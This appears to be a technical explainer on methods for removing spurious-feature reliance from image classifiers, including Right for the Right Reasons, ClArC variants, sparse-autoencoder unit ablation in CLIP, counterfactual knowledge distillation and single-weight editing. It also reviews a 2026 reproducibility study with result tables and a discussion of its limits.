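Right for the Right Reasons, a method from 2017, adds a penalty to the training loss for attribution in regions that the engineer has marked as irrelevant. In a general form,

$$L = L_{class} + \lambda \sum_p m_p A_p^2,$$

where $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, $m_p$ is 1 in the forbidden region and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

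In the two-feature bird classifier, the background's gradient attribution is its weight $w_s$, so the penalty is $\lambda w_s^2$. The table shows the accuracy after fitting the classifier with a squared loss at a 95/5 mix.

| $\lambda$ | Majority | Minority | Average at 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 23.2% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 75.4% | 89.4% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 83.3% | 84.9% |

A strong penalty raises accuracy on the minority subgroup close to 84.1%, the best possible worst-group accuracy in this model, without any subgroup labels. However, someone has to mark the forbidden region in each image, which is impossible for a feature such as sex in CelebA.

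Anders and colleagues also point out that a network can be manipulated to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped using the feature, and the engineer should still test the network by swapping backgrounds.

### Finding the feature's direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of repairs that act on a direction in the network's activations, so they can also handle features without a region of their own, such as a colour cast. They need a label $q$ for some images that records whether the feature is present. One way to estimate the direction from the activations $x$ in a chosen layer is

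$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(x, q)}{\text{var}(q)}.$$

For a yes/no label, this vector is the average activation of images with the feature minus the average activation of images without it. Delzer and Bender report that it usually worked better than the original form of concept activation vector, which uses the weights of a linear classifier.

All the images used to estimate $v$ should come from one class. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, the bird signal and the background signal from the two-feature model. Among landbirds, water and land images differ on average by (0, 4), which is the background direction. Across both classes at a 95/5 mix, they differ by (1.8, 4), because most birds on water are waterbirds. Removing this mixed direction would leave a single signal that classifies 95.8% of the minority correctly but 53.6% of the majority.

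### Projecting the direction out

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) gives every image the same value along the feature's direction. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it replaces the activations $x$ with

$$h(x) = x - v\,v^\top(x - z),$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the feature.

To see when this damages the core feature, let $c$ be the bird's direction and $s$ the background's, both of length 1. With $y$ and $a$ as before (+1 for a waterbird and for water, −1 otherwise), the activations are

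$$x = y\,c + 2a\,s + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose the bird direction $c$ = (1, 0) and the background direction $s$ = (0, 1) are orthogonal. Without noise, a waterbird on water is at (1, 2) and a landbird on water is at (−1, 2). If landbirds on land, at (−1, −2), provide the reference $z$, the projection moves the two images to (1, −2) and (−1, −2). The background then no longer distinguishes any images, and the bird signal is unchanged.

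However, the old classifier would now label both birds "landbird", because with weight 1 on the bird and 2 on the background, it gives −3 and −5. Retraining the layers after the projection fixes this and gives 84.1% accuracy in every subgroup. The earlier layers must stay frozen, or the network may encode the background in a new direction.

**Overlapping directions.** Let $s$ = (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. The waterbird on water is at (2.2, 1.6). Setting its component along $s$ to zero subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). The landbird on water ends up at (−0.64, 0.48). This removes the background but also shrinks the bird signal from 1 to 0.8, while the noise is as large as before.

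| Cosine between bird and background | Bird signal left | Best accuracy after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 78.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 72.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 62.3% |

The loss affects every image, including ordinary ones that the classifier classified correctly. It also affects every class, which matters for features such as flowers that are spurious for "monarch butterfly" but core for "daisy".

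Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the same formula but sets $z$ to the average of the images *with* the feature. Every image then seems to have the feature, and the network has to be retrained to tell the classes apart using other features.

### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the network with an extra loss,

$$L = L_{class} + \lambda\left(\nabla_x\,[m \cdot f(x)] \cdot v\right)^2.$$

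Here $f(x)$ contains the class scores and $m$ gives each class a weight. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts that class from the repair, so a network could, for example, still use flowers to recognise daisies.

With weights (1, 2) and $v$ = (0, 1), the bird classifier's sensitivity is 2 and its penalty is $4\lambda$. If the directions overlap, a very strong penalty has the same drawback as the projection, because the only weights insensitive to $s$ = (0.6, 0.8) are multiples of (0.8, −0.6). A weaker penalty allows a compromise.

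### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features in CLIP

An engineer can also switch off the units of a sparse autoencoder that respond to a spurious feature. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this without retraining CLIP:

1. Train sparse autoencoders on the activations of each of CLIP's 12 layers.
2. Split the training images by whether they have the spurious attribute, and select the units whose average activation is higher by at least $\tau$ in images that have it.
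3. Set those units to zero in one layer when classifying new images, and use validation images to choose $\tau$.

They chose $\tau$ in two ways. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy, while under the relaxed rule they accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other subgroups. On CelebA, they reversed the usual task and predicted a person's sex, with blond hair as the spurious feature. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in the best layer.

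| What they switched off | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| CLIP's own neurons, strict rule | 78.9% | 22.4% |
| Autoencoder units, strict rule | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| CLIP's own neurons, relaxed rule | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Autoencoder units, relaxed rule | 86.7% | 36.6% |

Switching off random autoencoder units raised worst-group accuracy by at most about one point, so the choice of units mattered. But the CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst subgroup of only 180 people. If so, the strict gain is six more people classified correctly, and the relaxed gain is 16. Joseph and colleagues also picked the best layer by its test accuracy, which favours layers that did well by chance.

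On Waterbirds, even the best result is far below the 90% that retraining can reach. One reason may be that the rule selects only units that are more active on one type of background, so evidence from the other type remains. Chen and colleagues disabled concepts for both types.

The method did better against misleading text written on an image, such as the word "tiger" on a photograph of something else. On one of three benchmarks, switching off about 1% of the units in the last layer raised accuracy from 54% to 79%. On the other two, accuracy rose by four and six percentage points.

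### Generating counterexamples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds the missing minority images to the training set. It first appeared in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The later version by Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, works as follows:

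1. For each training image, an image generator looks for a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's prediction.
2. A teacher, either a person or a trusted model, decides whether the true class has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the new image joins the training set with its original label. For example, if the generator turned a forest into a lake and left the sparrow alone, the result is a new landbird on water.
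4. If the true class has changed, the classifier used a core feature, and the image is discarded.
5. The engineer retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

The teacher only has to recognise the class, so nobody has to name the spurious feature beforehand or label subgroups. The method also works when the minority subgroups are empty.

Bender and colleagues choose among versions of the classifier using *feedback accuracy*, the share of generated validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A high value means that flipping the prediction usually requires changing a core feature.

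They checked that the teacher matters by replacing its decisions with random ones, which reduced a classifier to guessing. The generator also matters. On three datasets where the original classifiers averaged between 51% and 55% across subgroups, their generator raised the average to between 79% and 95%, while each of three older generators failed to improve at least one classifier.

Generating the images takes a lot of computing, so *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses CFKD with a faster generator.

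### The 2026 reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with Group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR) on five two-class datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Sex |
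| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast of two hospitals |
| Follicles | Early or growing follicle in a rat ovary | Size of the follicle |

The datasets were deliberately kept small, as they often are in medicine. Each dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images, so the four subgroups made up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the data. In the asymmetric version, the feature split one class evenly and the other 98/2, which gave subgroups of 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%. Each 1% subgroup therefore had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles had 1,507 images in their natural proportions, and its rarest subgroup made up 7.8%.

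All the repairs started from the same ResNet-18, trained from scratch on each dataset version. Most of these networks classified every training image correctly but failed on new minority images, a sign of memorisation.

The next table gives the test results when every method except CFKD had the true subgroup labels. Each cell shows the average of the four subgroup accuracies, then the worst-group accuracy, both in percent. The bottom row averages the nine rows above it.

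| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
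| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
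| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average subgroup accuracy in six of the nine rows. Its lead was much smaller for worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four rows and RR-ClArC in three. P-ClArC and Group DRO were about equal by that measure. Neither version of the datasets consistently favoured one method.

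On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated tissue images but could not tell what was wrong with them, because judging such images requires a pathologist. An engineer who uses CFKD in a specialised field could face the same problem.

The methods also differ widely in how much computation they need. P-ClArC needed seconds to find the direction and usually a minute or two of fine-tuning. RR-ClArC made each pass through the data 10% to 100% slower and sometimes needed more than 200 passes. CFKD needed the most computation, since it requires training an image generator and then making four new images for each original.

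### Subgroup labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender also ran the other four methods with subgroup labels inferred by SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. SpRAy failed on both versions of CelebA Blond, where a person's sex is visible in many parts of the face, and on one version each of CelebA Smiling and Camelyon17.

The labels were nearly perfect for Squares, but much worse for small subgroups in the other datasets. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one minority subgroup, and only 20% of them had the right label. There were so few minority images that their heatmaps may have had too little in common to form a cluster.

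Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They already knew which feature was spurious, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results, since even the best layer for the heatmaps varied between datasets.

Some of the results counted as failures for SpRAy might still have helped an engineer looking for unknown problems. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in CelebA Blond, it often grouped them by background colour. The bar and the background colour could both be spurious features that the researchers had not planned.

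The table shows how average subgroup accuracy changed when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
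| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most scores fell, but label errors can't explain all the changes. On Squares, where the labels nearly matched the true ones, P-ClArC lost 9.0 points in one version and RR-ClArC gained 7.2 in the other. On CelebA Smiling, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8% with the poorer labels. Differences of several points between methods in the main table may therefore be due to chance.

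### Tuning with two validation images

Much of this instability probably comes from choosing settings on a validation set with two images per minority subgroup. Accuracy on such a subgroup can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a poor model gets 30% of minority images right. With two minority subgroups, it has a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of getting all four validation images right. If an engineer tries 100 settings that all give equally poor models with independent errors, there is a 56% chance that at least one model gets all four right.

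When validation accuracy is a poor guide to test accuracy, methods with many settings suffer most. For P-ClArC, the choice of layer, class and type of direction alone gives 52 combinations. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with a projection after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with layer 6. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, while the same settings with the other type of direction would have given 81.1%.

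RR-ClArC has even more settings, including a penalty strength that Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to 10 million. On CelebA Smiling with SpRAy labels, the 20 models with the best validation scores had very different test scores. One of them did about as well as the best model with true labels, so the estimated direction was good enough, and the wrong labels in the validation set led to a poor choice of model.

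Group DRO and DFR have few settings to tune, which limits this problem. CFKD avoids it by using feedback accuracy and mostly default settings. An engineer with very few minority images should therefore fix most settings in advance and, if possible, spend any labelling budget on more minority images for validation.

### How independent is the comparison?

Sidney Bender led the development of CFKD and its image generator, and both of the study's authors co-wrote the 2025 paper on the method. Five of the nine CFKD scores for average subgroup accuracy also appear in that paper, so the two publications are not independent confirmations.

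The set-up also put the older methods at a disadvantage. DFR had to reuse training images, only 32 in most datasets. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so DFR had little to correct. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already memorised its data. Delzer and Bender acknowledge both points. They made these choices so that every method would start from the same network and data.

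CFKD, by contrast, used a teacher model trained on data with equal subgroups. The teacher stands in for a human expert, who would have had to judge about 4,000 generated images for each dataset of 1,000. CFKD's advantage over DFR on Camelyon17 was much smaller in the 2025 paper when a pre-trained pathology model replaced the network trained from scratch (75.2% compared with 73.6% when only the last layer was trained).

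A comparison by another group covers a different repair. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, teach a copy of the network's last layer to recognise the spurious feature, find the connection that matters most for it, and change that one weight in the original network. For a class with weights $w$, the new value of weight $w_j$ is

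$$w_j' = r\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}\right) + (1 - r)\,w_j,$$

where $r$ sets the strength of the edit. For the bird classifier with weights of 1 on the bird and 2 on the background, a full edit ($r = 1$) changes the background's weight to −1. The classifier would then treat water as evidence of a landbird. At $r = 2/3$, the weight is exactly zero, so the choice of $r$ is crucial.

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Hakemi and colleagues list.

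| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| ExMap with DFR | 92.5% | 84.4% | – |
| Single-weight edit | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |

With ample data, the edit is about as good as DFR on Waterbirds, better on MetaShift and worse on CelebA. It requires subgroup labels for at least some images, because the rule for choosing $r$ depends on which subgroup is currently worst, although Hakemi and colleagues describe the edit as free of such labels. They also used CelebA's records of each person's sex to teach the copy. Their comparison doesn't include CFKD or any ClArC method, so it can't confirm the ranking in the 2026 study.
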